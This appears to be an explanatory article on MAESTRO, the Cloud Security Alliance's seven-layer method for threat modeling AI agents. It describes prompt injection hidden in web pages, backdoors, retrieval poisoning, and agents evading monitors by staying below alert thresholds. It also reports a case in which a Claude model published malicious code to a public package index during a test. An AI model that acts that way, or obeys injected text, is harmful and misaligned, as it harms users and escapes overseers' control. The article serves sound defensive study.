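# MAESTRO: the Cloud Security Alliance's layered method for threat modeling AI agents

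## What is MAESTRO, and why was it made?

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for finding security threats in systems that contain AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Ken Huang, who runs an AI training and consulting firm, introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), a post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association. An analyst using MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the language model up to the marketplace where agents meet their users, and lists the threats to each layer. The analyst then looks for attacks that begin in one layer and cause harm in another.

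Huang made MAESTRO because the established methods of threat analysis were developed for conventional software. He thought they gave analysts too little help with a program that decides for itself what to do next.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent uses the same kind of model as a plain chatbot, but the model can direct actions as well as return text. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an agent's usual parts. The model plans by breaking a goal into steps and deciding which to take next. Memory stores what happened earlier, either within one session or across many. Tools let the agent act, for instance by browsing the web, running code or calling another company's online service. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents from a database and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

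These parts work in a loop. The software around the model sends it the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, such as a search of the customer database. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step based on the result. Some developers restrict this loop to a fixed workflow, while others leave nearly every decision to the model.

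Agents often connect to tools and to each other through shared protocols, and analysts have applied MAESTRO to several of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting a model to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, lets an agent pay for things on a user's behalf.

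### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

A model receives web pages, documents and tool results as text, alongside the instructions it is supposed to follow. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains instructions, in white type on a white background, to recommend that hotel and email the user's travel history to a given address. A human visitor wouldn't see them, but the agent reads them along with the room prices and may follow them.

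Huang (2025), in *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*, attributed the weakness to models that mostly give a user's instructions the same authority as the developer's. Agents that browse the web are the most exposed, because they read text from strangers at nearly every step. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) ranks prompt injection as the most pervasive attack on them for that reason.

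Text can also mislead an agent when nobody intends harm. *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a test of its hacking skills, one of Anthropic's Claude models read a fictional setup document that mentioned a Python software package. No such package existed, so the model published one. To do this, it obtained an email address, passed a phone check, and opened an account on the public index from which Python programmers download packages. The malicious code it uploaded ran on fifteen real machines in about an hour. The model's prompt had wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

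In the hotel example, the point where the page's text enters the agent's input is a trust boundary, a place where data or control passes between parts of a system that should not fully trust each other. Another is the point where the agent's request reaches the email tool. A boundary without a check can be exploited. OWASP gives the example of an agent that has permission to run database queries. If the agent does not verify who is asking, a user with few rights can get it to run a query that the user could never run directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, where the deputy is a program with more privileges than the person it serves.

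Checking each tool separately is not enough either. OWASP warns that an agent can chain tools in ways nobody planned, such as fetching sensitive data with one tool and then putting it in a reply the user can read.

### Threat modeling and STRIDE

Threat modeling means working through such possibilities systematically, ideally while the system is still being designed. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber sums it up in four questions that the security specialist Adam Shostack popularized. They ask what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough.

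STRIDE is the best-known method for identifying what could go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended that every Microsoft product team use it at the design stage. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them, then checks which of six kinds of threat apply to each element. Microsoft had earlier asked its engineers simply to brainstorm, and found that they did much better with some structure. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples apply them to agents.

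| Category | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A rogue program passes itself off as an airline's booking agent |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorization | An intruder edits the documents that an agent retrieves |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A customer denies having told an agent to place an order, and no log settles it |
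| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | An agent copies one client's records into its reply to another |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming a system | A flood of requests makes an agent unavailable to its users |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A junior employee gets an agent to run an administrator's query |

Huang writes that MAESTRO extends STRIDE and two other methods, PASTA and LINDDUN. PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) is a seven-stage analysis from the attacker's point of view. It starts with the organization's objectives, ends with the impact of an attack, and ranks threats by risk. LINDDUN covers privacy threats and sorts them into kinds, such as linking a person's records or identifying someone from supposedly anonymous data.

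### The gaps Huang claimed

Huang reviewed these three methods and three more (OCTAVE, Trike and VAST) and came to much the same conclusion about each, that it was useful but needed additions before it would suit agents. He grouped what he thought was missing under four headings.

An agent makes its own decisions, so an analyst cannot easily list in advance what it will do. Huang argues that older threat-modeling methods struggle to represent this autonomy and often leave out agents whose goals no longer match their intended purpose. His example is a corrupted stock-trading agent that might maximize losses instead of gains.

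**Attacks on machine learning.** In data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data, which could teach a self-driving car to misread stop signs. An evasion attack alters the model's input instead, as when someone puts specially designed stickers on a stop sign. Model extraction means copying a commercial model by sending it queries and studying the answers. Huang criticizes the older methods for giving no specific guidance on these attacks and for overlooking how erratically a model can behave when its input is malformed or unexpected.

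Huang writes that STRIDE does not explicitly address what happens when multiple agents share an environment. For example, agents working in one market could secretly coordinate to manipulate prices, and agents competing for resources could cause harm that none of them intended.

Some security problems affect the agent system as a whole. When nobody can see why a model acted as it did, it is hard to trace an incident to its root cause or audit the agent for compliance. Agents also depend on a supply chain of outside models, software libraries and datasets. An attacker may have compromised a model before the developer downloads it, and there is often no record of where its training data came from.

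Huang supports these claims with examples, but he does not analyze an agent with STRIDE or PASTA and show what the analysis missed. Some of the claims are also weaker than others. Poisoning a dataset is a kind of tampering, and an agent that poses as another is spoofing, so an analyst who already knew of these attacks could file them under STRIDE's existing categories. Huang partly concedes this by crediting STRIDE with catching data tampering and denial of service, and his own threat lists include denial of service in four of the seven layers. For threats like these, his objection amounts to saying that STRIDE has a category for the attack but does not prompt analysts to look for it.

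The points about drifting goals and interaction are more serious. When trading agents settle into a harmful pattern, there may be no impostor, altered data or stolen permission, in which case an analyst using the six categories will find little. The case of the invented Python package began similarly, with a document that nobody had tampered with.

Much of the post also reflects an earlier kind of AI. Several of its examples involve road signs and image recognition, while prompt injection appears only near the end, as the threat to one type of conversational agent. Huang gave prompt injection more prominence the following month in his analysis of OpenAI's Responses API.

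OWASP partly agrees with Huang. Its guide describes STRIDE and PASTA as rooted in traditional vulnerabilities, says that practitioners must expand them or map them to AI, and calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE. But OWASP decided not to build the guide on MAESTRO or any other single method. It reasoned that a formal methodology can put off newcomers, and that MAESTRO covers ordinary software and machine-learning threats, while the guide was only about agents. OWASP's support is not fully independent, since Huang is a core contributor to its list of the top ten risks for language-model applications.

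### From a blog post to an adopted framework

Before MAESTRO, Huang had described a seven-layer reference architecture for agents, which is a general plan of the parts that such systems contain. In a post published on 6 February 2025, he built the MAESTRO threat-modeling method on those layers.

MAESTRO was published in a blog post and was not a standard, though its appearance on the Cloud Security Alliance's site can make it look more official. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *History*, security specialists and industry leaders founded the CSA in December 2008 to promote the safe use of cloud computing. Its members now include cloud providers, AI companies, startups and large corporate customers. Volunteer working groups produce much of its guidance, and the CSA also maintains catalogues of security controls, keeps a public registry of provider assessments and awards professional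 certificates. It is not a regulator, and companies adopt its frameworks by choice or because a customer asks them to. Huang was co-chair of its AI safety working groups when he published MAESTRO, but the post carried his name alone. He called it a blog post in the text and again in March. In the post, he invited readers to try the method and help develop it.

Others began using MAESTRO within weeks. On 23 April 2025 OWASP released its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which combines OWASP's own list of agent threats with MAESTRO's layers, according to TrustThink's catalogue entry. A playbook based on that guide, *MAESTRO: 00 - Overview*, presents the two as complements and suggests that a single call to a language model, with no tools, memory or autonomy, probably does not need the method. Also in April, *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*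 (2025) applied the layers to MCP, and at the end of the month Huang and Habler's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (2025) applied them to A2A. By August 2026, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) had extended the method's use to payments, identifying threats to AP2.

Leath and Huang (2026), who have an interest in the method, wrote in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that threat modeling in companies lagged behind as developers put coding assistants and other agents into live use.

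On 22 June 2026, the CSA released *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which has ten layers, for open peer review. On 13 August, Huang wrote on the CSA's blog that the alliance had officially adopted MAESTRO. He did not say when the alliance had adopted it or which version, and the framework he described still had seven layers.

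## What does each layer contain?

MAESTRO's seven layers come from *AI Agent Tools and Frameworks* (Huang and Huang, 2025), a chapter in a Springer book that used them to organize a survey of the software then available for building agents. The AI model sits at the bottom and the finished application at the top. Each layer hides its inner workings from the layers above, so a team can, for example, replace its database without rewriting the rest of the agent. When Huang built MAESTRO on these layers, he added a list of threats to each one, with fifty threats in total.

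| Layer | What sits there | Threats on Huang's list | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation Models | The language model or other AI model at the agent's core | Adversarial examples; model stealing; backdoors; membership inference; poisoned training data; reprogramming | 6 |
| L2 Data Operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval pipelines | Data poisoning; theft of stored data; model inversion or extraction; denial of service; data tampering; compromised RAG pipelines | 6 |
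| L3 Agent Frameworks | The software libraries that run the agent | Compromised components; backdoors; input validation attacks; supply chain attacks; denial of service; evasion of the framework's controls | 6 |
| L4 Deployment and Infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | Compromised container images; orchestration attacks; altered setup scripts; denial of service; resource hijacking; lateral movement | 6 |
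| L5 Evaluation and Observability | Tests, logs, dashboards and alerts | Manipulated test results; compromised monitoring tools; denial of service; evasion of detection; leaks through logs; poisoned monitoring data | 6 |
| L6 Security and Compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | For AI agents that do security work: poisoned data; evasion; takeover; breaches of regulations; bias; unexplained decisions; model extraction | 7 |
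| L7 Agent Ecosystem | Applications, marketplaces and registries of agents | Compromised agents; impersonation; identity attacks; tool misuse; goal manipulation; false ratings; integration flaws; flaws in specialized agents; repudiation; compromised registries; manipulated discovery; manipulated pricing; inaccurate descriptions | 13 |

### L1: Foundation Models

L1 contains the model that chooses the agent's actions. Developers can pay to use a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, or download an open one such as Mistral and run it themselves. Most real systems use both kinds, according to survival8's *AI Agent Tools and Frameworks (Chapter 2)* (2026), a blog summary of the Springer chapter.

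In a backdoor attack, someone trains the model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The attacker does this by adding training examples that pair a rare phrase with the unwanted behavior. Suppose a company downloads a model to review its programmers' code, and an attacker has trained that model to approve any file containing a certain comment. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because no tester would think to include the comment.

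Membership inference threatens the people whose data went into the model. Models often respond more confidently to examples from their training data than to similar new examples. An attacker who has someone's medical record can submit it to a model and look for that extra confidence. If a clinic trained the model only on records of patients with HIV, discovering that the record was in the training data reveals the diagnosis.

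Huang uses "reprogramming" to mean turning a model to a malicious task that its developer never intended, as when a fraudster gets a customer-service model to write scam emails.

### L2: Data Operations

L2 covers the data an agent relies on and the software that prepares and stores it. Much of this data sits in a vector database. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. survival8 also puts an agent's memory in this layer.

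An attacker can exploit retrieval by planting a passage that closely matches an expected question. For example, an accounts agent might look up payment instructions on a company's internal wiki. Someone with permission to edit the wiki could add a page called "Current bank details for our cleaning contractor" that gives their own account number. The agent would find the page because it matches the question, and send the next payment to that account. This would be an example of what Huang calls a compromised RAG pipeline.

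Data poisoning happens earlier, during the model's training, so it needs a different repair. Deleting the false wiki page stops the agent from finding it again, but a model that has learned from poisoned data keeps the bad behavior until its developer retrains or replaces it.

Some agents search several times before answering and use the first results to decide what to look for next. survival8 presents this as a way to cross-check facts and reduce errors. Repeated searching can also give a false passage more influence, because it may shape later searches as well as the final answer.

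### L3: Agent Frameworks

An agent framework is a software library that runs the agent's loop, tracks its progress and handles errors. LangChain is a widely used general framework, while AutoGen specializes in groups of agents that work together by exchanging messages.

Input validation attacks succeed when a framework passes text to other software without checking it. For example, an agent might answer questions about spreadsheets by writing and running short programs. If a user uploads a spreadsheet with a line of code in a column heading, and the framework copies that heading straight into the program, the computer runs the attacker's code along with the agent's.

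Frameworks also depend on many smaller software packages, often written by volunteers. An attacker who takes over one of these packages can add code that steals the passwords of every agent whose developer installs the next update. Huang lists this as a supply chain attack.

His entry on framework evasion concerns agents designed specifically to get around the framework's controls. But an agent may also get around them without being designed to. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send email outside the company. The agent calls a permitted tool, which triggers an automatic request to another service, and that service sends the email. Huang recommends writing rules about outcomes as well as about particular tools. A rule against any message leaving the company would cover both direct and indirect sending,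 if the company could enforce it.

### L4: Deployment and Infrastructure

L4 is the infrastructure the agent runs on, whether in a cloud provider's data center or on a company's own machines. Developers often pack an agent into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. A system such as Kubernetes starts, stops and connects the containers. Scripts for a tool such as Terraform set up the servers and networks.

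An attacker who changes one of those scripts can weaken every system the company builds from it. Removing a single rule might expose an agent's customer database to the internet, and the hole would reappear each time an engineer ran the script. In lateral movement, an intruder breaks into a poorly protected machine and uses it to reach a more valuable one. For example, a test server might hold a saved password that also works on the server where the live agent runs.

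These are mostly ordinary cloud attacks, and a competent security team would look for them whether or not the system contained an agent. But agents make costs harder to predict, since they can call tools unexpectedly or get stuck repeating a step. survival8 therefore includes limits on steps, running time and spending in this layer. Huang's entry on denial of service covers an attack that overwhelms the servers, but not an agent that runs up a huge bill by itself.

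### L5: Evaluation and Observability

L5 contains the tests developers run on an agent and the tools for monitoring it in use. According to survival8, agents are harder to test than models because a tester can't just compare an answer with the correct one. An agent makes a series of decisions in an environment that may change as it works, so developers also measure what a task cost, how well the agent adapted and whether it stayed within its limits. Monitoring products such as LangSmith and Langfuse help them trace the agent's decisions and find what went wrong.

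The records can themselves become a security problem. If an agent helps patients book appointments, its logs may contain their symptoms, and everyone with access to the monitoring dashboard may be able to read them. This kind of leak, which Huang attributes to misconfiguration, doesn't require an attacker.

A malicious agent can escape notice by staying below the level that sets off an alarm. If the monitoring system alerts staff when an agent reads more than 100 customer records in an hour, the agent can read 90 an hour and copy more than 15,000 in a week. Attackers can also interfere with the tests used to evaluate agents. A company selling an agent might give a public benchmark questions that resemble tasks its product handles well, which would lead buyers to overestimate the product's abilities.

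### L6: Security and Compliance

Huang draws the other six layers as a stack and L6 as a vertical column through all of them, since one rule can require measures in several layers. To follow a rule protecting customer data, for example, a company may need to encrypt its database (L2), restrict access to its servers (L4) and remove names from its logs (L5), and the rule fails if any of these measures is missing. In August 2026 Huang described security and compliance as "a property that either holds at every tier or does not". He added that switching off L6 removes a safeguard from all six other layers.

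MAESTRO gives security its own layer, even though one of its stated principles is that developers must build security into every layer. survival8 reports several practical reasons for the separate layer. It makes organizations take security seriously, lets them set policy in one place, helps them develop specialist staff, and gives them a place to manage legal duties, such as those under the EU's data protection law.

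The same summary matches protective measures to the other layers:

- secure training for the model (L1)
- privacy and access controls for data (L2)
- checks on inputs to the framework (L3)
- hardened servers (L4)
- monitoring for unusual behavior (L5)
- controls on who can use the finished agent (L7)

Huang's original MAESTRO post tells analysts to choose controls for each layer's threats, but it has no comparable list.

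The threats MAESTRO lists for L6 are much narrower than the layer's description. All seven concern AI agents that the organization is assumed to use as security tools. Suppose a bank has an agent that reads reports of suspicious logins and dismisses the false alarms. If the agent learns from past cases, an attacker could arrange thousands of harmless logins from an unusual location until the agent treats that location as normal, then log in from there with a stolen password. An attacker who also had a copy of the agent's model could test attacks in private until one went undetected.

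Other entries cover the risk that the security agent breaks privacy law by reading employees' personal messages, or protects some systems less well than others because of bias in its training. If nobody can explain why it ignored an alert, the bank will have trouble finding the cause of a break-in.

A company without AI security agents can use little of this list, even though it still has passwords to protect and laws to follow. Huang later used the layer more broadly in his ORCHIDEAS article, where he assigned the theft of an agent's credentials to L4 and L6. He recommended credentials that expire within minutes and work only for the software that received them.

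He also connected L6 with two gradual failures of human control. "Autonomy creep" occurs when a team keeps loosening an agent's limits for convenience, until the agent can do far more than anyone approved. "Approval fatigue" occurs when people receive so many requests to approve an agent's actions that they stop reading them. The original L6 list includes neither failure, and both can occur without an AI security agent.

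### L7: Agent Ecosystem

In L7, agents interact with users, other software and each other. The layer includes agents for a single industry, such as those that review legal documents, and agents for tasks common to many industries, such as scheduling. Huang describes the layer as a marketplace, and many of its thirteen threats resemble fraud in online shops.

A registry lists the available agents and the addresses where other programs can reach them. If an attacker changes the address in an airline's entry, a travel-booking program that looks up the airline will send its customers' passport details to the attacker. A fraudster can also post hundreds of false reviews so that a malicious agent appears near the top of the search results. Sellers can overstate what an agent can do, so a clinic might buy one to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations without knowing that it recognizes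 only the most common medicines.

Repudiation, one of STRIDE's six categories, appears here in a form adapted to agents. Huang describes agents that deny having performed an action, which leaves nobody clearly accountable. Suppose two companies' agents negotiate an order, and the buyer's agent later reports that it never agreed to the price. Without a reliable record linking the agreement to that agent, the seller would struggle to prove that it had.

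Two L7 entries have little to do with marketplaces. In agent tool misuse, someone manipulates an agent into using its tools harmfully, and in goal manipulation, an attacker changes the agent's goal. Both can happen to a single agent that works inside one company and never deals with other agents, so an analyst who skipped L7 because the company had no marketplace would miss two of the most important threats to its agent.

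### Repeats and omissions in the original list

Some of the fifty entries repeat threats listed in other layers. Huang lists data poisoning in both L1 and L2 and defines it both times as corrupting training data. Model extraction appears in L1 as model stealing, in L2, and in L6, where the target is a security agent. The L1 and L2 entries describe the same extraction technique, but the L2 entry also covers model inversion, in which the attacker reconstructs the training data instead of the model.

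Some threats are worth listing in more than one layer. An overloaded database and an overloaded testing system both count as denial of service, but different teams may run them. The first stops the agent from working, while the second could let a faulty agent go into use without proper testing. Backdoors in L1 are behaviors the model has learned, whereas those in L3 are hidden functions in the framework's code, which a programmer might find by reading it. There is less reason to separate the two data poisoning entries, unless one company trains the model and another maintains the data.

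The repeats make simple counts misleading. L7 has about a quarter of the entries, but this doesn't show that a quarter of an agent's risk lies there. Huang divides the marketplace's problems finely, with separate entries for false reviews, a compromised registry and manipulated search results, but gives an agent's whole retrieval system a single entry.

Prompt injection is missing from all seven lists. Huang covers it later in the post, where he describes eight common designs for agent systems and names a threat or two for each. Even there, he describes an attacker who writes prompts to get past the agent's safety filters and obtain harmful answers, which is closer to jailbreaking by the user. In the hotel example, the user is the victim, and the attacker hides instructions on the page without prompting the agent directly.

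Several entries come close to covering the hotel attack. The page could count as an adversarial example (L1), since someone wrote it to fool the model. Emailing the user's travel history would be tool misuse (L7). Huang's definition of input validation (L3), which seems the natural category, concerns user inputs that let an attacker run code, whereas the hotel page contains only ordinary sentences. The lists don't explain prompt injection, though an analyst who already understood it could place it under one of the entries.

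By May 2026 Huang had placed prompt injection more clearly, with the ORCHIDEAS article assigning "intent drift through prompt injection" to L1 and L3. The article proposes a defense in which the system records the user's original request and checks each action against it instead of trusting the model's latest reasoning. A request to compare hotels would not authorize the agent to email anyone, so the system would block a message even if the model had followed hidden instructions to send one.

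The eight designs contain other threats that are absent from the seven layer lists, so analysts who use only those lists would miss them. In a system where one agent supervises others, an attacker who controls the supervisor can direct all its subordinates. Where many agents share an environment, one attacker can create many fake agents to influence a vote or distort a market, which is called a Sybil attack. An attacker can also give false human feedback to an agent that learns from its users.

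None of the fifty entries mentions an agent's memory either. If an attacker persuades a shopping agent to remember that its user prefers a certain seller, the false preference could affect purchases for months. Huang's entry on data tampering is broad enough to include this, but doesn't mention that an agent might write the false information into its own records.

### MAESTRO v2

The second version of MAESTRO has ten layers in three groups, which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) calls operational domains. The CSA's summary does not name the layers or list their threats. It says the domains follow the CSA's reference architecture for agents, which the alliance published the same day in *AI Agents: Architecture and Control Plane* (2026). That architecture divides its ten layers as follows.

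| Layers | Domain |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge |
| 4–7 | Agency, Environment, and Execution |
| 8–10 | Governance and Accountability |

If v2 uses the same arrangement, it changes the order and grouping of the layers as well as their number. Infrastructure was L4 in the original, above the model, the data and the framework, but is in the lowest domain of the new architecture. Governance was part of L6, along with every other security matter, and now has a domain with three layers.

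The CSA attributes the expansion to what it calls Agency Risk. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent can act directly on a company's live systems. The CSA compares a compromised agent to an insider threat, such as a dishonest employee, because the agent already has legitimate passwords and access. The agent also works much faster than a person.

Several layers in v2 cut across the rest of the system, and together they cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. In v1, only L6 did this. Monitoring was part of L5, an ordinary layer in the stack, and the main threats to an agent's identity were in L7. The CSA calls the new cross-cutting layers horizontal, while Huang called L6 vertical, but in both cases the controls are supposed to apply throughout the system.

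According to the summary, these layers enforce a centralized "Trust Control Plane". In computing, a control plane is the part of a system that sets rules and directs the parts doing the work. For an agent, the control plane might limit which databases the agent can read and shut the agent down if it tried to open another. The summary does not explain how the Trust Control Plane would work.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes a similar idea in more detail. The Agentic Control Plane is how an agent's owner directs, monitors and governs the agent. Its controls are spread across all ten layers rather than held in a single product, layer or service. That sounds different from a centralized plane, though a company could have both by setting its rules in one place and enforcing them in many. It is unclear from the CSA's summaries whether the two planes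 are the same.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses MAESTRO to identify the risks and a separate method, the Agentic Trust Framework, to supply the controls. Under that framework, agents gain more freedom as they prove trustworthy, moving through four levels named after jobs, from intern to principal. Because the framework supplies the controls, MAESTRO may not need its own complete catalogue of defenses.

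The Cloud Security Alliance still labeled MAESTRO v2 "Open Peer Review" in September 2026. Reviewers had until 10 July to comment on the control plane paper and on the first paper in the series, *AI Agents: Definition, Capabilities, Taxonomy* (2026). The alliance then closed both reviews and promised final versions.

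## How does an analyst find threats that cross layers?

After listing the threats to each layer, an analyst has to work out how an attacker could combine them. Huang made this one of six steps in a MAESTRO analysis.

| Step | What the analyst does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decompose the system | Sorts its parts into the seven layers and records what the agents can do, what their goals are and how they interact | A map of the system by layer |
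| 2. List threats per layer | Goes through the list for each layer and adapts the entries that apply | A list of threats to this system |
| 3. Identify cross-layer threats | Studies how the layers interact and how a weakness in one could affect others | Descriptions of possible attack chains |
| 4. Assess risk | Rates the likelihood and impact of each threat | A ranked list |
| 5. Plan mitigations | Chooses controls for the most serious threats | A plan of what to fix |
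| 6. Implement and monitor | Puts the controls in place, watches for new threats and revises the analysis as the system changes | Working controls and an up-to-date threat model |

Huang describes the work but not the documents it should produce, so the last column shows what an analyst would normally have after each step. Some of the instructions lack detail. For step 4, Huang refers analysts to a risk matrix that the post does not contain.

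The advice on mitigations is fuller. Besides controls for single layers, Huang recommends four that work across layers, which are overlapping defenses, secure communication between layers, monitoring of the whole system, and a plan for incidents that affect several layers. Huang also recommends controls specific to AI, including red teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses. Huang doesn't match any of these controls to particular attack chains.

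### Five kinds of cross-layer threat

Huang sorts cross-layer threats into five categories:

- A supply chain attack crosses layers when, for example, a malicious update to a framework library (L3) makes every travel agent built with it leak passport numbers to other agents (L7).
- Lateral movement crosses layers when an intruder goes from a server (L4) to the customer database (L2).
- In privilege escalation, an attacker or an agent gains permissions it should not have in one layer and uses them in another.
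- In data leakage, one layer exposes sensitive data from another, as with the patients' symptoms in the booking agent's logs (L5).
- In a goal misalignment cascade, one agent's distorted goal spreads to others. Poisoned sales data (L2) might teach a forecasting agent to exaggerate demand, and a purchasing agent that trusts the forecasts (L7) would then order far too much stock.

The cross-layer categories overlap. An intruder who enters through a compromised library, steals an administrator's password and copies a database has carried out a supply chain attack, escalated privileges and leaked data. Supply chain attacks and lateral movement also appear in the lists for L3 and L4, so an analyst may record the same problem twice. The categories are more useful for describing a known attack chain than for finding a new one.

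### From a container to the model

Huang gives one example of a complete chain. An attacker exploits a flaw in the container software (L4) to get into a running agent. The attacker then uses the agent's access to put malicious data in its data store (L2). When the developer next updates the model (L1) with data from that store, the model learns from the malicious data.

Three teams might be responsible for these layers, and each would see only part of the attack. The infrastructure team could patch the container and consider the incident resolved weeks before the poisoned update changed the model's behavior.

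The last link depends on whether the company trains the model on its data. Many companies use a provider's model without training it themselves, so for them the attack would stop at L2. The agent might still retrieve the malicious data and act on it, but the model would be unchanged.

### The size of the search

An attack can start in one of MAESTRO's seven layers and do harm in another in 7 × 6 = 42 ways, counting L4 to L2 separately from L2 to L4. It can pass through three different layers in 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways. With the ten layers of MAESTRO v2, these counts would be 90 and 720.

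The numbers are even larger for individual threats. Huang's fifty entries form 2,102 ordered pairs of threats from different layers. An analyst who spent five minutes on each pair would need more than four working weeks. These counts leave out attacks that pass between two parts of the same layer and attacks that return to a layer they have already passed through.

Huang's instructions for this step take up two sentences, and they don't explain which interactions to examine first or when to stop.

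Most of the possible routes don't exist in any given system, because an attacker can use a route only if data, commands or access can pass along it. For example, if an agent can read a policy database but can't change it, the analyst can rule out every chain in which the agent rewrites the policies.

A data flow diagram, like the one drawn for STRIDE, helps an analyst find threats that cross layers. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labeling each flow with its type of data and protocol. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries and focuses on the flows that cross them. Leath and Huang's tool, TITO, automates some of the tracing.

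A diagram that shows only data flows can miss routes an attacker could take. In Huang's example, the attacker gets from the container into the agent because the agent runs inside it, whether or not the two exchange data. The analyst also needs to record which parts share servers, passwords or accounts.

Some practitioners, such as Schneider in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, work through multi-step attack scenarios first, then use MAESTRO's layers to check that they haven't missed any part of the architecture. They start with scenarios because attackers plan a sequence of actions, while older threat models tend to treat each attack as a separate event.

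### What the OWASP guide adds

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide* from OWASP gives analysts worked systems to learn from. It is also the credited source for the MAESTRO playbook's *Agentic Risk Factors*, which covers four properties of agents. They are not threats in themselves, but they make other threats more dangerous, harder to detect and more likely to spread:

- Non-determinism means that a model can respond differently to identical inputs. A different answer (L1) can lead to a different search (L2), a different tool call (L3) and a different log entry (L5), so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an attack.
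- Autonomy means that an agent acts without approval for each step. An error can pass through several layers before anyone has a chance to intervene.
- Agents have their own identities, with passwords and permissions. A single account with too many permissions can connect layers that should be separate.
- Agents communicate with each other and with tools. If two agents share a memory, one can influence the other without sending a message, which bypasses any checks on messages.

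An analyst considers all four factors at each layer and again for the system as a whole. This adds some detail to the cross-layer step that is missing from Huang's two sentences. For instance, the analyst can ask which accounts work in more than one layer.

The guide applies MAESTRO to an expense reimbursement agent, to ElizaOS (a framework for agents that trade on blockchains) and to MCP. According to the MAESTRO playbook's *Case Studies*, these are plausible scenarios based on common designs and known attacks, not real incidents.

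In the ElizaOS case, a malicious plugin could steal the keys to an agent's cryptocurrency wallet. An agent stuck in a loop could submit the same transaction repeatedly and pay a fee each time. Several agents reacting to the same market signals could cause a price crash, even if nobody attacked them or told them to cooperate. Because blockchain payments are almost impossible to reverse, the recommended defense is a firm spending limit that stops the agent before the money leaves.

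The expense agent's most dangerous threat begins when the model invents a rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt, as described in the MAESTRO playbook's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*. The real policy requires a receipt for anything over $25. The agent saves the invented rule in its memory, which feeds the same retrieval system as the company's policies. Later an employee claims $950 without a receipt. The agent searches for the relevant policy, finds the invented rule and pays.

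Reviewers who each checked a single layer might all miss this. One checking the model would note that the model sometimes makes things up. Another checking the data store would look for outsiders tampering with documents, and a third checking the framework would see the agent using its payment tool correctly. The MAESTRO playbook concludes that only cross-layer analysis would reveal the complete chain. This slightly overstates the method's advantage, since a data reviewer who asked which programs could write to the store would have found the crucial flaw without tracing the rest.

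*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes additions to the guide, based on research into multi-agent security, to cover failures it misses. These include reasoning that breaks down between the agents that plan a task and those that carry it out, and agents that overfit to the metric used to judge them.

### The community playbook

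The playbook is an open-source project that turns the OWASP guide and Huang's framework into a detailed procedure. Its first version dates from February 2026. It adds a longer catalogue of threats, a shortlist of cross-layer patterns and a ten-phase process.

The MAESTRO playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* starts with OWASP's fifteen threats, T1 to T15. They include memory poisoning (T1), which is missing from Huang's original lists, and goal manipulation (T6), which covers prompt injection. The catalogue continues to T47, with two numbers reserved for future use, and adds twelve "blindspot vectors". In one, a tool's owner waits until a company has approved the tool, then changes its description to alter how agents use it.

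The numbers above T15 can cause confusion because they come from the playbook, not OWASP's official list. The playbook uses T16 for a model's inconsistent treatment of identical cases, but OWASP used it for the abuse of protocols such as MCP and A2A when it extended its own list in December 2025. A report that cites "T16" therefore needs to name the list.

For the cross-layer step, the MAESTRO playbook has seven patterns to check:

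| Pattern | Layers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hallucination to tool misuse | L1, L2, L3 | The model invents a rule, and the agent retrieves it and acts on it |
| 2. Framework exploit to compliance bypass | L3, L4, L6 | An attacker alters the agent's workflow and uses weak server controls to avoid an approval |
| 3. Data poisoning to other systems | L2, L3, L7 | False data leads an agent to a wrong decision, which it shares with other agents |
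| 4. Log manipulation to fraud | L3, L5, L6 | A compromised agent deletes selected log entries and keeps its actions within normal limits |
| 5. Cascading trust failure | All | An attacker uses each compromised part's access to reach the next |
| 6. Confused deputy | L3, L6, L7 | An outside system trusts the agent's account, so a user gets more access than they should have |
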